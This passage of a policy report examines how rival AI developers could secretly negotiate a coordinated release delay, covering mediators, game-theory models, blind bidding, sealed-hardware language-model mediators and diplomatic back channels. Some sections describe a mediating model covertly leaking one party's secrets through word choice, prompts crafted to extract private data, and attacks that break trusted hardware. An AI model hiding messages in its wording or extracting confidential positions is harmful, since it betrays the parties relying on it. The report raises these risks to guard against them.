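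Nineteen groups simply chose whether to contribute. In the other 20, participants made conditional offers by entering thresholds, and the computer selected the largest group that worked. In some groups, all members knew that the project benefited everyone equally. In the rest, each member had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it, and only they knew whether this was the case. These were the contribution rates over the last ten rounds, counting only people who benefited:

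| | Conditional offers | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits known to all | 93% | 60% |
| Benefits private | 81% | 53% |

Conditional offers let a group grow without anyone taking a risk. Suppose three members contribute and two hold out. The holdouts earn 28 points each, but would earn 30 if all five contributed. Each holdout can safely offer to contribute if the other four do. If only one makes this offer, nothing changes, and if both do, all five contribute.

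A single holdout has no such reason to join. When the other four contribute, it earns 34 points and they earn 24. The four can't pressure it by withdrawing, because if each will contribute only alongside the other three, one withdrawal ends the project and leaves everyone with 10. Reischmann counts four contributors and one holdout as a stable and efficient outcome. For A, B and C, a similar outcome would mean holding their models back while D went ahead.

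Reischmann and Oechssler later reported that all the stable outcomes in their experiment fitted this theory. The results are less encouraging for a single confidential attempt. In Reischmann's experiment, the groups with conditional offers contributed about as much as the others in the early rounds, and contributed more only later. Participants could see everyone's conditions from previous rounds, which A to D would want to keep secret. When benefits were private, contributions collapsed near the end, partly because some people tried to take advantage of a group that was cooperating and broke it up.

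*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) tested offers of amounts, such as "I will contribute *x* units if the total reaches *y*", which are closer to bargaining over the length of a delay. With full information, nearly 80% of outcomes were efficient, and people contributed significantly more than when they could not attach conditions. When participants did not know one another's benefits, ordinary voluntary contributions did equally well.

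## Human mediators who carry offers in confidence

Developers could also give their conditional offers to a human mediator. John Dunlop, a US Secretary of Labor in the 1970s and an authority on settling disputes, wrote in 1984 that mediators are especially useful near the end of a negotiation. By then, even a small concession can make a party look ready to give in completely. The party can avoid this by telling only the mediator what it would accept. Once both sides have privately accepted the same terms, the mediator brings them together and tells them that, "even if they do not know it, they have an agreement".

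A and B could use a mediator like this:

1. She meets A alone and asks for the longest delay it would accept. Then she meets B alone and asks for the shortest.
2. If the two answers are incompatible, she tells neither side what the other said. She asks each whether it can move.
3. As soon as A's number is at least as high as B's, she announces a deal to both.
4. If they have no deal by an agreed date, she tells them only that.

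The mediator's announcement reveals as much as a computer's would. But she also learns both positions, and her behavior can reveal them. If she visits A three times in a week and keeps asking about 70 days, A can guess roughly what B wants.

But a human mediator can help a company work out its own position. A's managers may never have determined the longest delay they could accept. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti model a mediator who alternates between private meetings with each side and helps each gradually discover what it would lose and gain from a settlement.

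### Why hidden offers help

*Mediation* (Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics, 2003) includes Dunlop's account and models this kind of filtered communication, where an offer stays hidden until it is compatible with the other side's. Two parties choose from a fixed list of possible agreements. Each knows its own limit but not the other's, and both lose by waiting. They can improve their offers to the mediator at any time but can never withdraw them.

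When two parties bargain face to face, a party that makes a concession gets a worse deal and also shows that it is weaker than the other side thought. Ponsatí found in earlier work that if the parties look only at the current offers and beliefs, they never compromise. Each holds out for its favorite agreement until one of them gives in entirely. A mediator lets each party move to a compromise without the other seeing it. This doesn't always work, because a party that expects the other to ignore compromises has no reason to offer one.

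Jarque and colleagues calculated what compromises are worth. In terms of delays, one of their examples has A's maximum anywhere from 25 to about 81 days and B's minimum anywhere from about 19 to 75, with all values equally likely:

| Delays that the parties use | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|
| 25 or 75 days | 0.034 |
| 25, 50 or 75 days | 0.095 |
| Five lengths, 12.5 days apart | 0.063 |
| Nine lengths, about 6 days apart | 0.034 |

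Adding a 50-day option nearly triples the gain. If A would accept at most 60 days and B at least 40, they can never agree on 25 or 75, but both can accept 50. Offering more lengths lets a few more such pairs agree, but it also slows everyone's concessions, and with nine lengths the extra waiting cancels the whole benefit. The best number of lengths depends on how the developers' limits are distributed, so three is not always best. Still, a mediator probably does better to offer a short list than to let the developers name any number of days.

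The ban on withdrawing offers is meant to prevent probing. Without it, the parties would offer a compromise briefly to check whether the other side was offering it too, and then take it back. Developers might not want to be bound forever, since a bad test result or a rival's new model could change their minds. They could agree that every offer expires after, say, 30 days and that nobody can withdraw one earlier.

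In *Economic Rationales for Mediation*, Brown and Ayres (1994) also argued that mediators create value by controlling what the parties learn about each other. A mediator can end the talks when her private meetings show that no deal is possible, which spares both sides from revealing more. She can also tell A, in deliberately vague terms, what she heard from B, such as that B "has some room to move". This helps only if A can believe her, and game theorists disagree about when A should.

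### Can a mediator without power prevent a conflict?

Mediators took part in 46% of international crises between 1990 and 2001, according to figures quoted in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). The paper finds that a mediator, who can only make recommendations, can do just as well as an arbitrator, who can impose a settlement on countries that have agreed to take part.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 30 of it. A strong country would take the remaining 70 from a weak one, while two equally matched countries would expect 35 each. Each country knows its own strength and thinks the other is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country therefore expects 52.5 from a war, so it would refuse an even split if it knew nothing more about the other's strength.

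The countries tell the mediator their strength in private. For these numbers, the paper's formulas give her the following policy:

| What the countries tell her | What she does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong one and 30 for the weak one five times out of eight, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Recommends 50 each half of the time, otherwise quits, and they fight |

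A weak country gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because it gets 43.75 on average whether it lies or not. If it is honest, it gets 50 against a weak rival and an average of 37.5 against a strong one. If it lies, it averages 62.5 against a weak rival but only 25 against a strong one, because half of the time the mediator quits and the country is left with nothing.

An arbitrator would give a strong country 62.5 whenever it faced a weak one. A mediator can't recommend that, because the strong country would realize that its rival was weak and fight for 70. So she sometimes recommends 70 and sometimes 50, with an average of 62.5. When she recommends 50 to a strong country, the chance that its rival is weak is three in seven. War would then also be worth 50 to the strong country, so it has no reason to refuse.

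With either the mediator or the arbitrator, the chance of war is 12.5%. If the countries instead told each other their strength directly, the best honest arrangement would lead to war 20% of the time. A strong country that knew its rival was weak would always insist on 70, so a weak country would be more tempted to pretend to be strong. To deter that lie, the talks would have to fail four times out of five when both sides claimed to be strong.

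When both countries are strong, the mediator's policy requires her to walk away half of the time and let them fight, even though she knows both would accept 50. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, objects to models of this kind because a real mediator who wants peace would not walk away. Hörner and colleagues reply that mediators and disputants recognize the value of being able to quit, but they concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting. A mediator who wanted AI developers to slow down would also be tempted to rescue every deal.

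### When a go-between adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose Country 1 demands a share of a territory worth 100, and Country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 would have a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it 10. Fighting would cost Country 2 either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only Country 2 knows which.

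If Country 1 demands 50, Country 2 always accepts. If Country 1 demands 90, Country 2 accepts only if its costs are high. Demanding 90 therefore earns Country 1 either 90 or, if there is a war, 30, which averages 60. Since 60 is more than 50, Country 1 demands 90, and half of the time there is a war.

A mediator who learned Country 2's costs could prevent this by telling Country 1 when to ask for less. But if she does, a Country 2 with high costs will tell her its costs are low, because it then keeps 50 instead of 10. If Country 2 knows she will not pass the information on, it can safely tell her the truth, but then she has no effect on the outcome.

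Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for a wide range of negotiations. A mediator cannot produce any outcome that the parties couldn't reach by talking to each other, provided that:

- each side is unsure only about the other's private costs or preferences
- either side can reject a settlement and fight
- the mediator knows only what the two sides tell her
- she cannot offer rewards, threaten penalties or change the rules of the negotiation

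It makes no difference whether she is neutral or biased, or whether she meets the parties in private. The parties can even make random choices like those in the table above without her. Each announces a random number between 0 and 1 at the same moment. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is fair as long as at least one of them chose fairly.

The two papers reach different conclusions mostly because the countries in their models hide different things. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a rival's strength determines what a country would gain from fighting, so a mediator can prevent a war by leaving a strong country unsure how strong its rival is. In the model by Fey and Ramsay, each country already knows what a war would be worth to it. Learning about its rival doesn't change whether it should accept a given settlement, so a mediator can't help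 by withholding information.

Developers have secrets of both kinds. How much a 60-day delay would hurt B matters mainly to B, but how close B is to finishing a stronger model also affects what A could gain by going ahead. Mediators should therefore be more useful when developers are unsure who is ahead than when they are only unsure how much a delay would hurt the others. The theorem also doesn't cover coordination games, in which mediators can sometimes achieve more than direct talks. The assurance game, in which each developer wants to hold back if the other does, has a large element of coordination.

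Jarque and colleagues find that a mediator helps even though their parties hide only their own limits. But their mediator also changes the rules of the negotiation by holding the parties to their offers, and the researchers compare her with a restricted kind of face-to-face bargaining. If A and B hire a mediator, her power to hold them to signed offers may help them more than her skill at carrying messages.

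### Whom to believe

Kydd agrees that a mediator can't overcome bluffing simply by asking the parties how tough they are. He therefore assumes she has her own sources of information and asks when the parties should believe her.

Suppose the mediator tells A that B will walk away unless A accepts 75 days. If she favors B, or is neutral and only wants a deal, she has a reason to say this even if it's false, because A is more likely to give in if it believes her. But if she shares some of A's interest in a short delay, she would have told A if B were bluffing, so A can take her warning seriously. Kydd thinks this is why Serbia's leader listened to a Russian envoy in 1999, whereas Argentina's had ignored an accurate American warning about Britain in 1982. He notes a dispute over whether Russia was still on Serbia's side by then.

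A mediator may also need to reassure A that B will keep its promise. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that mediators who favor one side are ineffective at this, as are those who care only about cooperation. In a single round of talks, a mediator with no commitment to honesty for its own sake can reassure A only if she cares about the issue, holds a moderate view of it and is not too afraid of a conflict. One person may therefore not be suited to both tasks.

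The fear of getting caught can also keep a mediator honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more believable because the press is more likely to expose their lies. This safeguard would be weaker in secret talks between companies, where the press isn't supposed to know that a mediator exists.

Dunlop's method requires less trust in the mediator. If A and B have each signed an acceptance of the same text, she can show them both signatures, and neither has to rely on her description of the other's mood. She could still falsely say there was no match.

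### What happened when people used mediators

Evidence from international disputes suggests that a mediator's own knowledge matters. Fey and Ramsay report the political scientist Savun's estimates that a mediator with no independent information had a 1.4% chance of success and one with a great deal had a 39.7% chance. Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the countries in conflict. These ties also give a mediator influence, so information may not explain the whole difference. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) likewise found that diplomatic knowledge of the parties mattered for peace agreements between 1989 and 2005.

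Fey and Ramsay also reanalyzed data on 688 disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Countries may call in mediators for their hardest disputes, which would make mediators look less effective than they are.

A laboratory experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues avoids that problem. They had 212 students at the University of Maryland negotiate in pairs over a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had a mediator who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board. Others had one who could also offer aid or threaten sanctions. Both kinds made an agreement more likely, but only the second kind shortened the crisis and improved the results for the negotiators. The first kind may even have made the results slightly worse. The students could talk to each other directly, so the experiment doesn't test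 a mediator who keeps every offer hidden until two are compatible.

Cybersettle, a blind-bidding service that two American lawyers founded in the 1990s, let an insurer and an injured person enter secret amounts in up to three rounds. If the amounts overlapped or came close enough, the claim settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, neither side saw the other's figures, and they could keep negotiating or go to court. New York City used the service for claims against the city.

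People can adjust their numbers to offset the margin for near misses. Suppose A and B will settle at the midpoint even if A's number is up to ten days below B's. A can then enter a number five days lower than it would without the margin, and B one five days higher, and they will reach the same deals at the same midpoints. Insurance claims also suit this method unusually well, because both sides are bargaining over a single sum of money and a court will eventually decide if they fail. By contrast, nobody will impose a delay on A and B if they can't agree on one.

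An information escrow holds a sensitive message until certain conditions are met. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed it in *Information Escrows* for people who would report misconduct only if somebody else did too. Callisto, an American nonprofit, applies the idea by letting survivors of sexual assault record who attacked them. It discloses an entry only if another person names the same attacker. Callisto later added encryption so that its staff could not read the entries. It sends matches to a counselor, who contacts each survivor separately. This also makes it harder for someone to find out, by entering a name, whether anyone else has entered it.

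Developers could borrow two features from this. A could deposit its offer and leave it there, so nobody would need to call a meeting that might attract attention. The mediator could also be notified of a match first and check that every offer is genuine before telling anyone. But survivors who find one another usually have a common interest, whereas a developer that learns its rivals are willing to wait may prefer to overtake them.

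### Who could do it for AI developers

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, considered outside bodies for a similar role. Under the plan, developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models.

In one version of the proposal, a single auditor tests every developer's models, tells the other developers when one developer's model fails, and decides when they may resume. In another, each developer signs a separate agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum does no testing, but when one member reports a failure, it tells the rest to pause. According to the proposal, this arrangement might also avoid some problems with competition law.

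Both versions put someone between the rivals, but she carries test results and not positions. The developers have already agreed to pause by the time she becomes involved. A to D need someone at an earlier stage, and they could choose from three kinds of organization:

| Candidate | Who pays | What it already sees | Who could make it disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Safety information that members share | Courts and investigators, by subpoena |
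| Government AI institutes, such as those in the UK and US | Taxpayers | Models that developers submit for testing | Ministers and legislators, and the public through freedom-of-information requests, with exceptions |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Donors or clients | Models that developers let them test | Courts and investigators, by subpoena |

The Forum already has relationships with several of the developers that would need to agree. But it depends on the companies whose secrets it would hold, and a developer that isn't a member would have little reason to trust it. The Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, but the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how well it protects what members share.

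Government institutes don't depend on the developers for money, and some of their staff can handle state secrets. But they belong to governments with strong views about the AI race. An American institute would work for the same administration as Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has said the US can't pause. Even if the law protected A's offer from journalists, A might not want officials to know that it was willing to wait. A Chinese developer would have even more reason to avoid using it.

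Independent evaluators know the most about the models. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and two versions of Claude before their release, and *Coordinated Pausing* described it in 2023 as the only organization ready to serve as a common auditor. An evaluator could tell all four developers how close their models are to one another, and this kind of independent knowledge seems to make mediators effective. But many evaluators want AI development to be safer and slower, so by Kydd's argument, A should be skeptical if one of them says B won't settle for less than 90 days. An evaluator that relies on developers for access to their models also has a reason not to upset them.

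Giving everything to one organization is also risky. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that developers may hesitate to give a single auditor so much power, since a pause could cost them millions or even billions of dollars. It also notes that if there are several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. If the auditor also knew every developer's position, one leak or subpoena would expose what the four developers had built and what they would settle for.

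Dividing the work would be safer. An evaluator could report the same facts about the models to all four developers, while a retired judge or a law firm held their signed offers. The holder would compare the offers on a fixed date, announce the result and destroy any that didn't lead to a deal, unless a court had ordered them kept. This would not require understanding the models, giving advice or persuading anyone.

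## Language models in sealed hardware as mediators

A law firm that holds signed offers from four developers can check whether they match, but someone first has to write a text that all four would sign. That person has to learn what each developer wants and cannot forget it afterwards. A language model on a sealed machine could instead read the four positions and draft the text, and the machine would then erase the positions.

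The machine needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner. A TEE keeps its memory encrypted and prevents other software on the machine from reading it. It can also prove which program it is running, through a process called remote attestation. As Duddu and He (2026) explain in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a developer such as A can check this in three steps:

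1. A sends the TEE a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TEE hashes the program it is running, then signs the hash and A's number with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. A checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the hash with that of the program it approved.

A changed program would give a different hash, and the new random number stops the machine's owner from replaying an earlier answer. Duddu and He also hash the language model's file, which takes about a minute for a small model.

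Attestation tells A what is running, but not whether it is fair. A has to decide that beforehand by reading the program.

### An exception for safety research

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe what the parties must agree on in advance: a model, its instructions, and limits on what may go in and come out. A to D could each check the attestation and then send an encrypted statement that only the TEE can read:

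| Developer | Statement |
|---|---|
| A | We will wait 60 days if the others do, but our safety team must be able to study the new model during that time. |
| B | Sixty days is fine, as long as nobody uses a new model to build the next one. |
| C | We accept anything from 30 to 90 days if outside testers can see what everyone is doing. |
| D | We will wait two months. Safety research is fine if it doesn't become a loophole. |

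The mediating model could propose that all four developers wait 60 days, during which each may use its new model only for safety experiments that the outside testers have approved. A fixed menu would probably have missed this deal, because someone would have had to think of the exception beforehand. The developers would receive either "deal possible" with these terms or just "no deal", and the program would erase the statements. Each developer's board would still have to read and accept the terms.

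This version for AI developers is an untested sketch. In the closest example from Shumailov and colleagues, research teams want to know whether they are working on the same question. Each team submits a list of its projects, and the only output is yes or no. This would be hard to do with an ordinary cryptographic protocol because research ideas have no standard format.

Cryptographers can also run a language model under secure multiparty computation, without trusting any chip. But Duddu and He cite a system in which a model with 7 billion parameters takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of one). A proposal of 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, would take almost eleven hours. Four companies could wait that long, but the strongest models are much larger and would take longer.

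### Showing an idea without giving it away

Another design gives each side its own AI agent instead of using a neutral mediator. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to inventors, who have to show an idea to sell it, even though a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay.

Suppose an idea is worth 100 if the buyer invests in it, and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor shows nothing and keeps the 40, and the buyer gets nothing. With a TEE, the inventor's agent can show the whole idea to the buyer's agent. If they agree on a price, the TEE releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. In the model, the agents split the extra 60 evenly, so the buyer pays 70 and gains 30.

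Stephenson and colleagues prove that showing everything is then the only equilibrium, as long as the agents serve their owners perfectly and the idea isn't too valuable for the hardware to protect. To protect more valuable ideas, they divide the secret among TEEs from different providers. Suppose any provider that joins in stealing it has a 50% chance of exposing the theft. By their formula, if one provider can steal the secret alone, it is safe only if it is worth no more than the penalty for getting caught. If three providers have to work together, it is safe if it is worth up to 21 times the penalty. Nobody knows, though, what A's position is worth to its rivals or what penalty a chip manufacturer would face.

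The paper also allows for agents that make mistakes. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, which limits how much the agent can overpay. Developer A could similarly write its 60-day maximum into ordinary code, outside the language model, so that its agent could not accept 90 days, whatever the other side argued.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer showing the whole idea to proving selected facts about it. For example, a buyer who learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. B could make the same mistake if it asked only whether A would wait 60 days and didn't learn of A's exceptions.

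An agent can test whether an invention works, and a TEE can complete its sale. But the agent can't test whether A would really wait, and the TEE can't make A wait.

### Trials with people and with AI agents

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a confidential language model with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In some pairs, after the two sides agreed on a deal, the model interviewed each of them privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted.

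Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had used the model rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those who had not. The model changed the price in only two pairs. It mostly added terms that few pairs had thought to include, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer.

The stakes were low, with a bonus of at most $3. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. The experiment didn't use a TEE, so participants had to trust the promise of confidentiality.

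AI agents are less consistent about what they will reveal. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 (the agent revealed nothing) to 1 (it revealed the whole invention):

| Evidence the agent received | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was in a TEE | 0.45 |
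| The same statement and a successful attestation | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

None of the agents actually ran in a TEE, and the attestations were fake. An unsupported claim that an agent was in one still raised disclosure by almost half. A successful attestation added little on average, but only because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 71%. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park expected private negotiations of this kind to strengthen alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

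This gives A to D a good reason to use one mediator instead of four agents. A's engineers can check the attestation themselves and then send A's full position, so no language model has to decide how much to reveal.

### Who supplies the machine?

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that the same work defeated attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which run many language models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that its protections don't cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. The security expert Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products should withstand.

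If developer A hosted the mediator in its own data center, A would have physical access to the hardware. B, C and D should therefore insist on a site that none of the four controls, with guards or cameras that all of them trust. They could also copy the inventors' solution and divide the secrets among machines from different manufacturers.

Erasing the statements also takes some care. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remained in memory, so operators had to switch the power off and on again. The developers could send witnesses to watch the restart.

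States would need stronger protection. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks today's sealed hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it if the US or China tried hard to break in. He suggests a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that if states made a serious effort, such a center could within a few years help them check whether rules on AI development are being followed.

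Sealed hardware has already worked between an AI developer and a government body. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test a model on the institute's questions without Anthropic seeing the questions or the institute seeing the model. A researcher wrote the test code using a mock model and mock questions. Each side then read and approved the code, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Microsoft's cloud ran it on the real model and questions, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

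The test used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own model, and the institute's data was only five rows from a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which just over one was computing time. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the test, even though they were all on the same call. Four rivals would probably spend much longer arguing over a mediator's instructions.

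The pilot also left the model's design visible to the other side. That didn't matter with GPT-2, but it would if a company's best model were the mediator.

### Who supplies the model?

Developers A to D make some of the world's strongest language models, so each of the obvious candidates for mediator belongs to one of them.

Suppose A and B choose A's model as the mediator. The attestation can confirm that the TEE is running the file A supplied, but not what A trained the model to do. The model might interpret vague statements in A's favor. It could even pass B's secrets to A through its choice of words without anyone else noticing, for instance by writing "sixty days" if B would have accepted 90 and "60 days" if not.

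A model with public weights, made by none of the four, would be safer. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in a TEE effectively requires such a model, because the parties need to see what they are attesting. But they also warn that anyone can download the model and practice on it. D could privately test thousands of versions of its statement until it found one that reliably got D better terms or made the model reveal what the others had said.

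Some bias is easy to test for. The developers could run the model on four statements in all 24 possible orders, which should all give the same result. They could also swap the names in invented examples and check whether A still gets the same terms when it is called D. A bias toward polished writing would be harder to detect, as would a bias toward having everyone slow down that leads the model to treat a hesitant "perhaps" as a yes.

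Dividing the work would leave less room for such problems. The language model could turn each statement into a list of numbers and conditions, and ordinary code that everyone has read could decide whether the statements are compatible. An early test by Shumailov and colleagues supports this. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when it checked solutions to a puzzle about coloring the points of a network, but it did better when it wrote code to do the checking. On its own, it recognized only 14% of the correct solutions, although 83% of those it approved were correct. Current models are far stronger, but code is still much easier to inspect than they are.

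### Statements written to extract secrets

Duddu and He built a working system with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, and measured how well it protected secrets. In one task, several parties each submitted a private set of short texts, and the model had to identify the subjects that appeared in every set.

When Duddu and He used queries designed to extract the private texts, unprotected models revealed some of them in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They reduced this to between 2% and 4% by training the models to resist such queries and having a second model check every answer and rewrite any that revealed private information. The protected models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. That is too low for negotiating an agreement, but these were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

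A leak rate of 4% is still high if a developer can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, it has an even chance of learning something within 17 tries. The developers should therefore allow one statement each and no follow-up questions. They would then lose the benefit of interviews, which helped people say what they wanted in Yang and Nyarko's experiment.

The true leak rate may also be higher. The system protected only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that a detector had marked as sensitive. It would not have protected a sentence like "we would agree if our rivals did", which reveals a position but contains none of these.

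### What the terms give away

Even a mediator that never repeats a statement can reveal positions through the terms it proposes. If the draft includes an exception for safety research, everyone knows that at least one developer asked for it or needed it. If the draft promises D a weekly report from the testers, the others can guess that D asked for it or needed it. The mediator could hide which terms were requested by adding a few harmless ones that nobody asked for, but all four developers' legal departments would then have to approve them.

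Someone watching the machine could also learn the result early from how long the model takes to answer, because a page of terms takes longer to write than "no deal". Duddu and He prevent this by making the model always produce the same number of tokens and then discarding the extra ones.

If mediation fails, the mediator could report how close the developers came to agreeing. That would help honest developers decide whether to try again, but it would also make it easier to probe a rival's position.

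Yang and Nyarko's experiment suggests that it is safer to disclose private information after reaching an agreement. Their model requested it only after the two sides had agreed on a price, when a buyer could admit to being in a hurry without paying more. A to D could first use a simple protocol to find out whether they would all accept a 60-day delay, make the delay binding if so, and only then give a mediator the details.

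A won't accept the delay without its exception, so the first question would have to be whether they would accept 60 days "with an exception for safety research, to be agreed later". Someone therefore has to raise the exception before the confidential part begins.

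## Secret and unofficial channels between rival states

Suppose A, B and C are American and D is Chinese, and neither government will let its developers wait 60 days unless the other's do too. An American official who publicly proposed that all four wait would reveal her government's position before learning anything about China's. She could instead ask a Chinese official in private whether D might wait if the other three did. Governments often ask such questions through a back channel, a secret line of communication between officials that both sides can deny.

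Companies also use such channels. In *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, Pruitt (2008) describes a deadlocked negotiation over a government contract, which a NASA official had told him about. The lead negotiators left the room together, and once they were alone, one asked what it would take to reach agreement. They found a figure in between that the company's negotiator thought he could persuade his colleagues to accept.

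### Asking without offering

In formal talks, negotiators are not supposed to take back a concession. In a back channel, both sides usually understand that nothing they say is binding, so they can suggest an idea and drop it if the other side shows no interest. The American official can ask about 60 days without offering to wait, and her counterpart can reply, without promising anything, that Beijing might consider it.

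If a journalist finds out about a secret meeting, either government can dispute the report, claim the meeting was about something else, or say its official had no authority. Its leaders can also keep attacking the other side in public, which makes the denial more believable.

But asking the question would tell China that someone in Washington is considering a delay. An official could also ask only to find out the other side's position. The mediator in Jarque and colleagues' model prevents this by never letting a party withdraw an offer, but a back channel has no such rule. *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*, a working paper on talks between Israelis and Palestinians, notes that such talks have little or no binding force because participants are free to go beyond official positions.

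Secrecy also changes what people talk about. In 1993, Israelis and Palestinians were negotiating publicly in Washington and secretly in Norway. The Norwegian diplomat Jan Egeland, whom Pruitt quotes, thought the negotiators in Washington spent almost all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of their waking hours negotiating. Egeland had helped arrange the Norwegian talks, so he was not a neutral judge.

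People who use a back channel tend to be closer to their leaders than ordinary diplomats. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, argues that this lets them reveal what their side really wants and depart from its declared policy. In South Africa in the 1980s, for example, the government insisted on keeping private property under any future political system. In secret talks, the African National Congress tried to assure the government that this was not in dispute. *Negotiating peace in the shadows* adds that secret contact helps enemies find out whether the other side's leaders have the authority to deliver what they discuss.

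### The missiles in Turkey

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the US remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba. President Kennedy was willing, but he didn't want his NATO allies to see him trade away Turkey's defenses under threat.

That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said that the missiles in Turkey could be gone in four or five months, but that the president couldn't say so publicly. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The American missiles had left Turkey by the end of April 1963.

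Khrushchev tried to get the understanding in writing. Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter that described it, but Kennedy handed the letter back, explaining that it might surface one day and wreck his political career. Only a few of the president's advisers knew about the promise, and Vice President Johnson did not. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit mention of the deal from it.

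Khrushchev therefore had nothing to show anyone if the Americans broke their word. But he could check whether they had kept it, because missiles on launch pads are hard to hide. China would find it much harder to see whether A was using a new model inside its own data centers.

### Two sets of arms talks

In 1969, the US and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Official delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna, while Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, discussed the same subject privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, in Washington.

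The delegations could not agree on what to limit. The Soviets wanted to limit missile defenses first, and the Americans also wanted limits on the missiles themselves. In the private channel, Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise under which the two sides would negotiate a treaty on defenses together with a partial freeze on offensive weapons. Their governments announced it on 20 May 1971.

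Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, learned of the compromise only shortly before the announcement. He later complained that Kissinger had failed to settle whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines, which the delegation then had to negotiate. Wanis-St. John notes that Kissinger also hid several of his initiatives from the US secretary of state.

Still, the channel produced an agreement. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two accords in Moscow in May 1972, and the treaty on missile defenses lasted until the US withdrew 30 years later. The shortcut probably saved time, but it excluded the people most likely to notice the gap.

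### A message that McGuinness denied sending

Brendan Duddy, a businessman from Derry in Northern Ireland, carried messages between the leaders of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and British intelligence officers, on and off, for about 20 years. The political scientist Niall Ó Dochartaigh has used Duddy's private papers to reconstruct how the channel worked. By the early 1990s, it connected the British government with Martin McGuinness, a senior figure in the republican movement. The two sides used it to explore the conditions for open talks, starting with an end to the violence.

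On 1 November 1993, Prime Minister John Major told Parliament that sitting down with the IRA would "turn my stomach". Later that month, a journalist exposed his government's secret channel to the IRA, and it had to close.

Each side then published its own record of the exchanges, and the two differed. The British record included a message, supposedly from McGuinness, that the conflict was over and that the IRA needed advice on how to end it. McGuinness denied sending it. People still disagree about who wrote it. An intermediary may have written what they hoped McGuinness meant.

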